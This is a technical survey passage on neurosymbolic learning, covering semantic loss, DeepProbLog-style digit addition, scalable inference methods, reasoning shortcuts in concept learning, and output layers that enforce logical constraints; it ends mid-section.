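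Most of the MNIST gain came from pushing the network towards confident predictions. Xu and colleagues also tried a loss that only penalises uncertain predictions, and it reached 96.3%. Semantic loss has the advantage of extending to complicated rules, for which they knew of no straightforward version of that penalty.

They tested two such rules. In one task, a network had to mark the edges of a shortest path on a four-by-four grid, and the marked edges had to form a valid path between two given points. In the other, it had to predict how a person would rank four types of sushi, given that person's ranking of six others. All the figures are percentages on test examples:

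| Task and training | Single labels correct | Whole answer correct | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, labels only | 85.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 83.1 | 28.5 | 69.9 |
| Rankings, labels only | 75.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 72.4 | 13.6 | 55.3 |

The rule made the networks slightly worse at predicting individual labels but much better at producing a complete answer. Both networks were small and trained on few examples, so the baseline figures are weak evidence about larger models.

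About 30% of the predicted paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. Training lowers the semantic loss on the training inputs, but even a loss of zero on all of them would not guarantee that the network follows the rule on a new input. Marra and colleagues make the same point about penalties in general, and recommend a separate step that checks, restricts or repairs outputs while the system is in use.

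A network can have a low loss on an input and still make a prediction that breaks the rule. Suppose it outputs 0.4 for each of the ten agent labels in ROAD-R. The probability that at least one agent is present is 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994, so the loss for the rule that every box must have an agent is only 0.006. But with a threshold of 0.5, the network predicts no agent, which breaks the rule.

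## Learning hidden concepts through a logic program

A network trained with a penalty for breaking a rule can still break it on a new input. This cannot happen if a logic program computes the answer from the concepts the network recognises, such as handwritten digits. If the network reads two images as 3 and 5, the program can only return 8 as their sum. If the program is correct, a wrong answer means that the network misread an image.

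Labelling every digit takes work, so these systems usually learn by distant supervision, in which people label only the final answer. The training signal then has to pass from the answer back through the program to the network.

### Adding two digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced digit addition as a test of this approach. Suppose two images show a 3 and a 5, and the only label is their sum, 8. The program consists of one rule:

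addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". So images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z equals A + B. DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. It adds the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network. Here the network has a softmax over the ten digits, and its output for A is the probability of digit(X, A). The same network classifies both images.

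Let pₐ be the probability that the first image shows the digit a, and q_b the probability that the second shows b. Nine pairs of digits add up to 8. They exclude one another, and the program treats the two readings as independent, so

P(8) = p₀q₈ + p₁q₇ + p₂q₆ + p₃q₅ + p₄q₄ + p₅q₃ + p₆q₂ + p₇q₁ + p₈q₀

The loss is −ln P(8). Each probability appears in only one term, which makes the gradient simple. The derivative of P(8) with respect to p₃ is q₅, so the more certain the network is that the second image shows a 5, the more strongly the label pushes it to read the first as a 3. For the raw score of digit a, before the softmax, the gradient of the loss is

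∂L/∂zₐ = pₐ − pₐq₈₋ₐ / P(8)

The fraction is the probability that the first image shows a, given that the sum is 8. With an ordinary label, the gradient is the output minus the label, so the program in effect supplies probabilities in place of the missing digit label.

Suppose the network gives the first image the outputs in this table, and gives the second image 0.5 for 5, 0.3 for 3 and 0.2 for 6. All other outputs are negligible. Then P(8) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39.

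| Digit in first image | Output | Probability given the sum | Gradient for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.23 | +0.07 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

Gradient descent raises the score for 3 and lowers the other two. The score for 8 falls fastest, because an 8 would need a 0 in the second image.

A single sum provides much less information at the start of training, when every output is about 0.1. All nine pairs are then equally likely, and the label 8 shows only that neither image is a 9. Some labels are more informative, since a sum of 0 requires two zeros and a sum of 18 requires two nines. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn ones from pairs labelled 1 that contain a zero, and so on through the digits.

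Enough labelled sums determine every digit. Suppose the network reads each digit a as some digit f(a) and always gets the sum right. For two images of the same digit, f(a) + f(a) = a + a, so f(a) = a. With some other programs, the network can satisfy the rule while misreading the images. For example, if the sum is also an unlabelled image, the network can read every image as 0.

Reusing the same image in several sums also helps, and *NeuPSL* (2022) uses this by reasoning about overlapping sums together. If an image appears in a sum that equals 3, its digit is at most 3. If it also appears in a sum that equals 11, its digit is at least 2, so it must be 2 or 3.

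### Accuracy with few examples

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared the system with a convolutional network that predicted the sum directly from the images. They tested both on sums of one-digit numbers and of two-digit numbers:

| Numbers added | Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
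| One-digit | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

The plain network has to handle 100 combinations of digits in the first task and 10,000 in the second, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits in either. With 300 examples, however, DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs. The plain network was small and had to learn addition from the same examples, so the comparison measures how much it helps to be given addition, not how well the best plain network could do.

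The program can also describe faults in the data. In another test, the team replaced some of the training sums with random numbers and added a rule that a label may be random, with a probability that the system learns. When 80% of the labels were random, DeepProbLog with this rule got 73.2% of the test sums right, compared with 46.4% without it and 8.8% for the plain network. It estimated the share of random labels at 80.3%.

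### Other routes through the logic

Two n-digit numbers have 10²ⁿ possible combinations of digits. DeepProbLog compiles the combinations that give the right sum into an arithmetic circuit, which requires too much computation as the numbers get longer. NeurASP, from 2020, has a similar design but uses answer set programming, in which the user describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds them. Most later systems are designed to get a training signal with less computation.

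Scallop, from 2021, can keep only the k most probable ways of deriving the answer. In the example above, k = 1 keeps only the pair (3, 5). The program then treats the first image as certainly a 3, and the gradient for that score grows from −0.17 to −0.40. Discarding derivations reduces computation but strengthens the network's current best guess even when it is wrong. Valentin and colleagues point out that k does not directly control the error, which depends on how probable the discarded derivations were. In their tests on two-digit numbers, this version of Scallop averaged 82.6% with a standard deviation of 21 points, while exact inference gave 91.0%.

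Abductive learning, which Dai and colleagues presented in 2019, corrects the network's readings and trains it on the corrections. Abduction means reasoning from a result to facts that would explain it. Suppose the network reads 3 and 6 for a pair of images labelled with the sum 8. Changing the 6 to a 5 or the 3 to a 2 would make the readings match the label. The method picks a matching pair and uses it to label the two images. The network's probabilities can help decide which reading to change, but the reasoning itself is deterministic.

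*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) keeps the probabilities. It computes how likely each digit is given the sum (0.77 for a 3 and 0.23 for a 5 in the example) and trains the network on these probabilities as if they were labels. It treats them as fixed, so no gradient has to pass through the logic. Seibt and colleagues prove that with exact inference the network receives the same gradient as in standard training, as the formula for ∂L/∂zₐ suggests for addition.

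The method works with any inference program, including one that is impossible or computationally demanding to differentiate. For 100-digit numbers, training the network took 8.5 minutes and 36 GB of memory, while sending the gradient through the same inference procedure took 36 minutes and 91 GB. Accuracy on four-digit numbers fell from 92.5% to 33.4% when the method discarded the probabilities and trained only on the single most probable combination of digits.

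DPNL, the search by Valentin and colleagues that fixes one variable at a time, does not need differentiable logic either. It only needs a program that can run on incomplete input and determine whether the digits fixed so far settle the answer. If two two-digit numbers must sum to 63 and the program adds the last digits first, 90 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits give the wrong final digit. DPNL discards these pairs without trying any first digits, which leaves 1,000 complete combinations to check instead of 10,000. The result is still a sum of products of the network's outputs, so its gradient is easy to compute whatever language the program is written in. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) had already set out the core algorithm.

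A-NeSI, from 2023, trains a second network to approximate the inference. It runs the symbolic program on simulated inputs to produce training data, from which the second network learns to predict the probabilities of the answers. The digit network can then receive its gradient through the second network. This is fast, but the approximation error has no guaranteed limit.

Valentin and colleagues trained several of these systems on four-digit numbers with similar settings. Exact DPNL reached 83.2% accuracy and took 6.1 seconds of reasoning per example. The version that stops early reached 82.7% and took 0.27 seconds, while the best version of A-NeSI reached 65.8% and took 0.03 seconds. DeepProbLog timed out on numbers longer than two digits. The short training put A-NeSI at a disadvantage, since its developers had reported 92.6% on four-digit numbers after many more passes through the data.

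These methods have been awkward to compare because most come with their own software. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of parts for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. A user can write a rule once and switch between fuzzy and probabilistic logic, or attach the rule to an existing network. The software compiles rules into circuits that run on graphics processors. For three-digit sums, this reduced the time per query from 0.13 seconds in DeepProbLog to 0.00015 seconds. Moving to four-digit sums then multiplied the time by about 350.

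### A thousand digits

A program can avoid most of the combinations if the task divides into small steps. *CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to add long lists of digits. Four digits have 10,000 combinations, but a program can add them in two pairs, with 100 combinations each, and then add the two results. Each result has 19 possible values, so the last step has 361 combinations, for a total of 561. The method also compresses the table for each step, which introduces a small error.

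Choi and colleagues trained a network this way on sums of 1,024 digits, with only the total as a label. It learned to recognise 93.7% of individual digits but got the exact total right for only 2.7% of the test lists. Even those correct totals must come from errors that cancel out, since a network that misreads 6.3% of digits would almost never read all 1,024 correctly. A-NeSI got 1.2% of the totals right while recognising just 17.9% of the digits, so at this length the accuracy of the total is a poor measure of what a network has learned.

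Adding two 100-digit numbers is an easier problem than adding 1,024 single digits, whose total has at most four digits. The label is about 100 digits long, and each of its digits gives information about one column. CTSketch got 23.5% of the sums of two 100-digit numbers exactly right. A network that read each digit with 99% accuracy would get 13.4% right, so CTSketch's network must have read digits with slightly more than 99% accuracy. DeepSoftLog, a related logic system, got 25.6% right, but each pass through the training data took more than 20 minutes, compared with less than a second for CTSketch.

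### From short inputs to long ones

The rules of addition are the same for numbers of any length, so a program can handle longer numbers than any in the training data. Manhaeve and colleagues used the network they had trained on one-digit sums to add two-digit numbers, with no further training. It got 93.4% right, close to the 95.2% they obtained by training on two-digit numbers. The errors are roughly what misread digits would produce, since an accuracy of 97.2% on one-digit sums, which use two images, implies about 94.5% on two-digit sums, which use four.

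Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*, tested longer numbers. They trained four models on three-digit numbers. Two were plain networks with a memory, an LSTM and a differentiable neural computer (DNC). The third was DeepProbLog, which received the rules of addition. The fourth was their own system, which searches for logical rules while it trains the network. The table shows the percentage of sums each model got completely right:

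| Model | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 81.6 | 61.1 | 35.1 |
| DNC | 87.6 | 74.8 | 57.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 89.7 | 80.9 | out of time |
| Learned rules | 91.2 | 82.9 | 68.6 |

The plain networks did worse, but most of the decline in accuracy with length comes from having more images to read. Two 20-digit numbers contain 40 images, and a system that reads each image with 99% accuracy gets all 40 right 67% of the time, which is almost exactly the result for the learned rules. By the same calculation, the DNC's error rate per image stays between 1.3% and 1.5% at all three lengths, and the LSTM's rises only from 2.0% to 2.6%. So the plain networks had also learned a form of addition that carried over to longer numbers. The set-up helped them, since every model received the digits column by column, starting with the ones column.

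Liu and colleagues also tested the models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to predict the best next move from a picture. That move depends only on the sizes of the top disks, however many disks lie below. The models were trained on puzzles with five disks and tested on puzzles with seven or nine. DeepProbLog, again with the rules supplied, got 89.0% of the test sequences right. The model that learned its rules got 86.1%, the LSTM 79.3% and the DNC 66.7%.

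Other systems have generalized further beyond their training data. *Deep Symbolic Learning* (2022) learns both the concepts and the rule that combines them. One of its tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a string of binary digits has an odd or even number of ones. The system trained on sequences of four images and reached 98.7% accuracy on sequences of 20. The system in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) adds up the digits in a picture. On pictures with digit counts absent from its training data, it outperformed two general vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Both were small versions with about 7 billion weights, so the result is weak evidence about the large models of 2026.

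In their workshop paper, Marra and colleagues call results of this kind encouraging but confined to structured settings, and say the benefit depends on whether the encoded knowledge still holds in the new setting. The rules of addition are the same for three-digit and twenty-digit numbers, but many practical rules have exceptions that appear only in new situations, and a program would wrongly apply the old rule to them.

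### What someone has to supply

Someone has to write most or all of the program. DeepProbLog lets a network fill gaps in it. In one experiment, the program contained the bubble sort procedure for sorting numbers but left out when to swap two neighbours. A network learned this from examples of lists before and after sorting. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error. Systems that learn the whole rule still need some help. Liu and colleagues started theirs with 100 labelled digit images, and *Deep Symbolic Learning* had to train on single digits before it could learn to add longer numbers.

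A language model can sometimes replace the program. CTSketch treats the symbolic part as a black box when it is small enough to tabulate, and in one test GPT-4 identified the species of a leaf from the features the network recognised. Nobody has to write the rules, but the answers then depend on how accurately GPT-4 matches features to species.

The user also has to name the concepts and list their possible values, which is trivial for digits. For another leaf task, with 11 species, Valentin and colleagues used the leaf's margin (six possible values), shape (five) and texture (four), and a fixed decision tree that turns them into a species. DPNL identified 80.8% of the test leaves and DeepProbLog only 43.3%. Both compute exact probabilities, so the difference probably comes from the implementation or the training settings. A simple method that estimates the gradient from random samples reached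 79.6%, so exact inference improved accuracy only slightly on this task, which has just 120 combinations of features.

Keeping inference tractable also often takes expertise. CTSketch users have to divide a large program into steps by hand, which Choi and colleagues say may be difficult or impossible for complex tasks. EM-NeSy accepts any approximation but comes with no guidance on choosing one, and its results depend heavily on the choice.

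Learning hidden concepts can be hard even when the rules are short, as in Sudoku. In one version of the task, each example is a completed grid of digit images, labeled only as valid or invalid. A nine-by-nine grid has 81 images and about 10⁸¹ possible readings. DPNL classified 75.7% of the test grids correctly and A-NeSI 72.3%, both with a pretrained digit classifier. Without pretraining, A-NeSI reached 62% and the best version of EM-NeSy 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

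## Rules satisfied with the wrong concepts

When a logic program computes the answer, the answer always follows from the concepts the network outputs, but those concepts may be wrong. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gives correct final answers and obeys the rules while assigning the wrong meanings to concepts.

Marra and colleagues give the example of digit addition where the sum is also an unlabelled image. The network can then satisfy the addition rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

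As before, let f(a) be the network's reading of the digit a, the same for every image of that digit. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 forces f(0) = 0. The sum 1 + 1 = 2 forces f(2) = 2·f(1), and continuing up to 9 gives f(9) = 9·f(1). No reading can exceed 9, so f(1) is either 0 or 1. The rule therefore allows exactly two solutions, the correct one and the one that reads every digit as 0. A single image labelled as a 1 would rule out the second.

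Shortcuts can also occur when every final answer has a label. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light and may go otherwise. The training images have only the labels "stop" and "go". A network can report a red light whenever it detects either one, and never report a pedestrian. The car then brakes correctly in every scene. The mistake matters once engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians:

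| Scene | Network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle | Correct for emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | go | **stop** |
| Both | red light | stop | go | **stop** |

The emergency vehicle has the right rules and obeys them, but it does not stop for people.

This kind of failure only happens when concepts are unlabelled. In ROAD-R, people had labelled every concept in the rules, so a network that classified pedestrians as red lights would have had a high loss. Systems that learn concepts through a logic program are usually trained without such labels.

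### Counting the wrong mappings

Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let β(g) be the answer that the rules give for it. A trained network turns each true combination into a predicted one, α(g). A shortcut is a mapping α that changes at least one combination but leaves every training answer as it was:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

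According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Marconato, Teso, Vergari and Passerini showed how to count shortcuts. The method counts all the mappings the network could learn that satisfy the equation, then subtracts one for the correct mapping. The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the loss and the design of the network, so engineers can reduce it by changing any of these.

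Take a network that reads digits from 0 to 3, and suppose that the images of 1 and 2 always appear together with the label 3. The network can read the pair as (1, 2), (2, 1), (0, 3) or (3, 0), so there are three shortcuts. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, add a second pair, 0 and 3, which also sums to 3. Each pair now has four possible readings, which makes 16 combinations. Eight of them give every digit a different reading, and one of the eight is correct. Labelling the 1 also settles the 2, and leaves two of the eight: the correct reading and the one that swaps 0 and 3. (The paper gives four, which is the number left if two digits may share a reading.)

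More varied data would solve this problem. A pair of ones with the label 2 would force the network to read 1 correctly, and then 2 as well. But some rules allow shortcuts even when the data contain every possible combination. The "exclusive or" of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The inputs 00 and 11 both give 0, so the network can read each as 00 or 11, which allows four mappings. The inputs 01 and 10 also allow four. Combining them gives 16 mappings that always produce the right answer, and 15 of these are shortcuts. If the same network reads each bit separately, only one shortcut remains, which reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

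In general, if M combinations lead to the same answer, the network can map each of them to any of the M, which multiplies the number of possible mappings by M^M. Suppose the driving network also has an output for green lights, which do not affect the rule. Two of the eight combinations then mean "go" and six mean "stop", so 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 mappings give the right action in every scene, and all but one of them are shortcuts. Collecting more images does not help, because the count assumes the data include all eight combinations.

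A high count means that the final answers alone cannot be used to tell the correct mapping from the others. It does not make training likely to end in a shortcut, because many of these mappings would be strange for a network to learn.

Engineers can estimate the number of shortcuts before training. The rsbench suite, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, contains tasks prone to shortcuts and a tool for counting them. The tool writes the conditions on a mapping as a logical formula and passes it to a program that estimates the number of solutions. It assumes that the network reads each object separately, which keeps the formula manageable.

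Takemura and colleagues instead use a solver to check whether any shortcut exists. They prove that confirming there are none is coNP-complete. A program can quickly verify that a proposed shortcut works, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exist. Counting the shortcuts exactly is #P-complete, like the model counting used to compute semantic loss.

### When answers determine the concepts

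He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, treat each training answer as a constraint on how the network may name the groups of images it has learned to tell apart. They prove that the task is learnable if these constraints have exactly one solution. If there are several, no amount of further data can guarantee the right concepts.

For learnable tasks, they also give a sufficient number of examples. The concept error stays below ε if the number of examples N satisfies

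N > (1/κ) · ln(|B| / ε)

where |B| is the number of possible concept combinations and κ is the probability of the rarest one. For sums of two digits, with all 100 pairs equally likely and ε = 1%, about 920 examples are enough. The formula assumes that the network already groups images of the same digit together, so a network that starts from nothing needs more.

A small change to a rule can make a task unlearnable, as modular addition shows. If the label is the remainder of the sum after dividing by 9, the digits 0 and 9 have the same effect on every answer, so the network can swap them. The labels still determine the other eight digits. He and Li prove that with unlimited data, the average concept error is at most the share of concepts on which the solutions disagree, which is 2 out of 10 in this case.

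If the label is only the last digit of the sum, the network can misread every digit and still get the label right. It can read each digit as five more, wrapping round after 9, so that 3 becomes 8 and 7 becomes 2. The sum 3 + 4 then becomes 8 + 9 = 17, which has the correct last digit. Swapping just two digits would produce errors, so a check that looked only for swaps would miss this shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that, in general, ruling out swaps is necessary but not sufficient for ruling out shortcuts.

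Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proposed an easier test in 2023 for tasks in which one network reads every input. The test repeats the same concept in every position and checks whether each concept gives a different answer. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on have different sums, but exclusive or fails because 00 and 11 both give 0. For tasks that pass, Marconato and colleagues report a bound on the concept error proportional to the k-th root of the answer error, where k is the number of inputs. With two images, reducing the bound to a tenth requires reducing the answer error to a hundredth. But according to He and Li, many real tasks do not allow the same concept in every position, so the test does not apply to them.

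### Adding tasks and rules

Training one network on several tasks can remove shortcuts, because a wrong mapping must then give correct answers on every task to go undetected. He and Li tried this with remainders. When the labels are remainders after dividing by 2, 3 or 4 alone, they don't determine any of the ten digits. Combining the remainders for 3 and 4 determines all ten, while combining those for 2 and 3 leaves eight undetermined.

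Knowing a digit's remainders when divided by 2 and 3 is the same as knowing its remainder when divided by 6, so the network can still swap 0 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9. Only 4 and 5 cannot be swapped. Remainders for 3 and 4 give the remainder for 12, which is larger than any digit, so no two digits can be swapped. The experiments on handwritten digits agreed with this analysis.

A network trained on two tasks can still learn the wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues discuss a training set with two pairs of digits, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, and state that labelling the products as well as the sums leaves only the correct mapping. But the network can still swap the 4 and the 5, because their sum is 9 and their product is 20 in either order. A further label stating which digit is larger would prevent this.

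An extra rule can help in the same way. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding ¬(Red ∧ Green) to the driving task. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights would then break this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. This works only if the training data include such scenes, and it doesn't prevent the opposite confusion. A network could still classify every red light as a pedestrian, which would make an emergency vehicle stop at red lights unnecessarily.

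Even when only one solution remains, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue tested this with the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums settle 0 and 1. The others leave three possible readings of 2, 3 and 4: the correct one, (3, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 2). Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 rules out both wrong readings. The table shows the percentage of test digits that three systems read correctly, including the authors' own matrix method:

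| Sums in training | Possible solutions | Matrix method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 0.2 |
| Adding 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 0.2 |
| Adding 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| Adding 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 0.2 |
| Adding all three | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.2 |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images. A network using either shortcut reads those correctly but misreads every 2, 3 and 4, so it would score 41.1%. The matrix method needed two more sums than the theory requires before it came close to 100%.

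The results only partly support Takemura and Inoue's explanation that their method and NeurASP succeed because each network output is linked directly to one logical statement. When they ran NeurASP with an equivalent program that used arithmetic instead of listing the digit pairs, it scored 41.1% instead of 97.4% after the first added sum. The DeepProbLog result is hard to attribute to shortcuts. The sum 0 + 0 = 0 should have taught it to read zeros, which are about a fifth of the test images, so the implementation or the short training is a more likely cause. All these tests used handwritten digits, and Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that the findings may not carry over to more complex tasks.

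### Labelling a few concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. In the worst case, though, ruling out every shortcut would require labels for every combination, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and still misread the rest.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use one labelled image per concept as a prototype. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which acts as a position in space. The probability that image x shows concept c then depends on the distance between its position z and the position z_c of the prototype:

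P(c | x) = exp(−‖z − z_c‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − zⱼ‖²)

Training on the rules still moves the unlabelled images, but it moves them relative to labelled examples. If images of the same concept stay together, the network cannot mislabel the whole group without also misplacing its prototype.

Their main test was MNIST-EvenOdd, an rsbench task in which the network sees only some pairs of digits and their sums. The table shows how well the networks recognised the digits. The measure is the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, averaged over the digits and given in per cent:

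| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| The same, with an entropy term | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| Pretraining on one labelled image per digit, with altered copies | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| Prototypes from one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The entropy term pushes the network to use all the digits about equally often. Without it, labelling every 4 and every 9 helped little, although this takes far more labels than labelling one image per digit. Pretraining used the same ten images as the prototypes, plus more than 150 altered copies, but did much worse than the prototypes. So on this task, how the labels were used mattered more than their number.

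The benefit of prototypes was less clear on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes. They raised DeepProbLog's score from 25% to 94%, but pretraining on the labelled images reached 91%, so most of the gain came from having labels. The score with prototypes fell to 65% when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42% when two had none.

Real driving scenes were much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each, and the score rose only from 8% to 16%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. Digits and simple shapes form clear groups, whereas "pedestrian" covers people of all sizes in all kinds of scenes. An overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten kinds of remedy. Researchers have tried four on the driving task, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented every shortcut. The overview lists no results on that task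 for the other six.

### Independent concepts and false confidence

A network that cannot avoid a shortcut could at least output probabilities that reflect the uncertainty. If it has learned only from exclusive-or labels and is given a 1 followed by a 0, the readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the labels equally well, so it should assign 50% to each.

Independent outputs cannot express this doubt, as with the lamps under glare. Outputs of 50% would put half of the probability on (0, 0) and (1, 1) together, and both give the wrong answer. Training avoids that error by making the network certain of one reading, but the labels do not determine which. Van Krieken and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper on shortcuts that independence prevents networks from representing this kind of doubt under most sets of rules.

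Marra and colleagues regard independence as a modelling choice and reply that many neurosymbolic systems let concepts depend on one another directly. DeepProbLog treats its basic random choices as independent, but its rules can make several concepts depend on a common cause. For example, a program could make both readings depend on a random fact that determines whether the two bits are swapped.

The two positions are compatible. The proof covers systems that assume independence. Marra and colleagues accept that it matters for those systems and deny only that it reveals a limit of the whole field. Many systems do have this limit, because they assume independence to make inference faster. Removing the assumption lets the network represent uncertainty about its concepts but does not remove the shortcut.

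Marconato and colleagues describe two methods that use this. The first, called bears, trains a group of five to ten networks and adds a loss term that pushes them towards different shortcuts. In the driving task, one network might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but all would label green lights the same way. The average of their predictions is then uncertain only about the concepts that the rules leave open. The second method, NeSyDM, uses a single network that starts with all concepts hidden and fills them in step by step, so that later choices can depend on earlier ones. It matched or beat bears in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and in recognising concepts in unfamiliar data.

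People can also use the uncertainty to choose which concepts to label first, which reduces the number of labels they need. But agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all of them may have learned the same shortcut.

### What an explicit rule guarantees

Explicit rules keep some of their benefits even when a network learns shortcuts. If users need only accurate final answers that obey the rules, a network with the wrong concepts can work perfectly well, as long as the inputs and rules stay the same. The ordinary car in the example brakes whenever it should.

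An engineer may want to prove that a vehicle always stops when a pedestrian is on the road, but a verification program can prove only that it stops when the network reports a pedestrian. If the network had learned the shortcut from the driving example, the proof for the emergency vehicle would be valid, but the vehicle would still fail to stop for a pedestrian. Marra and colleagues therefore say that a formal guarantee covers what the user intended only if the symbols have the intended meaning.

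Explanations have the same weakness. When the ordinary car stops for a pedestrian, the system's explanation is that there is a red light. This accurately records what the program did but misdescribes the scene. Belle and Marcus list explainability and guarantees among the things that purely neural models lack. Adding a logic program makes the reasoning readable, but the first step still comes from a neural network, and the program cannot check it.

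Renaming the concepts after training sometimes solves the problem. If a network has consistently swapped 0 and 1, an engineer can swap the names back. Renaming fails when the network has merged two concepts. If it produces the same output for pedestrians and red lights, a new name can't separate them.

To find out which case applies, an engineer needs some images with labelled concepts, even if training used none. The test set can be much smaller than the training set. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, the engineer can estimate how often the network recognises a concept to within about three percentage points, provided the images resemble those the system will be used on.

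## Enforcing rules on the output

A penalty in the loss makes rule violations less likely but cannot prevent them all. To guarantee that predictions follow a rule, engineers have to restrict the output itself, either with a layer that can only produce predictions that follow the rule or with a program that corrects predictions afterwards. The guarantee then holds for every input, even one unlike the training data, and does not depend on how well training went. But it covers only the rule as written, and a prediction that follows the rule can still be wrong.

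### Raising one score to match another

If a network scores a picture 0.7 for Shark and 0.4 for Fish, then with a threshold of 0.5 it predicts a shark that is not a fish, which breaks the rule Shark → Fish. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) introduced the coherent-by-construction network, which adds a layer that gives Fish the larger of the two scores, so both become 0.7. Because Fish can then never score lower than Shark, no threshold can produce Shark without Fish. Some earlier methods would instead lower Shark to 0.4, which also satisfies the rule.

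The layer can push outputs in the wrong direction during training if the loss function is left unchanged. Suppose the picture shows a trout, and the network outputs 0.3 for Shark and 0.1 for Fish. The layer raises Fish to 0.3, so the cross-entropy is −ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.3), and both terms depend on the Shark output. The derivative with respect to that output is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 ≈ −1.9, so gradient descent would raise Shark, while the network's own output for Fish would receive no gradient. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss so that a high Shark score counts towards a correct Fish label only if the picture shows a shark. The derivatives are then +1.4 for Shark and −10 for Fish, so gradient descent lowers Shark and raises Fish.

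The same design handles rules with several conditions, including negated ones. For example, a medical image that shows the abdomen, but neither its middle nor its upper part, must show the lower part. The layer starts from the predicted labels and adds whatever the rules require, in time proportional to the number of rules. This works as long as no label depends, through a chain of rules, on its own absence.

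The layer can only add to the predicted labels, so every rule has to end in a label the layer can add. The rule ¬(Red ∧ Green) has no such label, since correcting {Red, Green} requires removing one. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that these networks therefore can't enforce all the ROAD-R rules.

### One branch for each alternative

*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) handles rules containing "or" by giving the network a separate output branch for each alternative. For example, a rule might require a number x to be at least 2 or at most −2. The network's raw output z can be any number, but g(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is always positive. One branch computes g(z) + 2, which is above 2, and the other computes −g(−z) − 2, which is below −2, so the output satisfies the rule whichever branch the network uses. For z = 1, the branches give 3.31 and −2.31. The network also learns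 how probable each branch is, and training favours the one that fits the data better.

This method accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over linear inequalities, but a person or program must first rewrite the rules as a list of alternatives, which can become far too long. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of alternatives in the trillions for the rule that a set of map squares must form a connected path.

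### Putting all the probability on admissible answers

Ahmed and colleagues' own layer starts from the probability q that the network gives each combination of labels y. It multiplies q by 1 if the combination obeys the rule and by 0 if it does not, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

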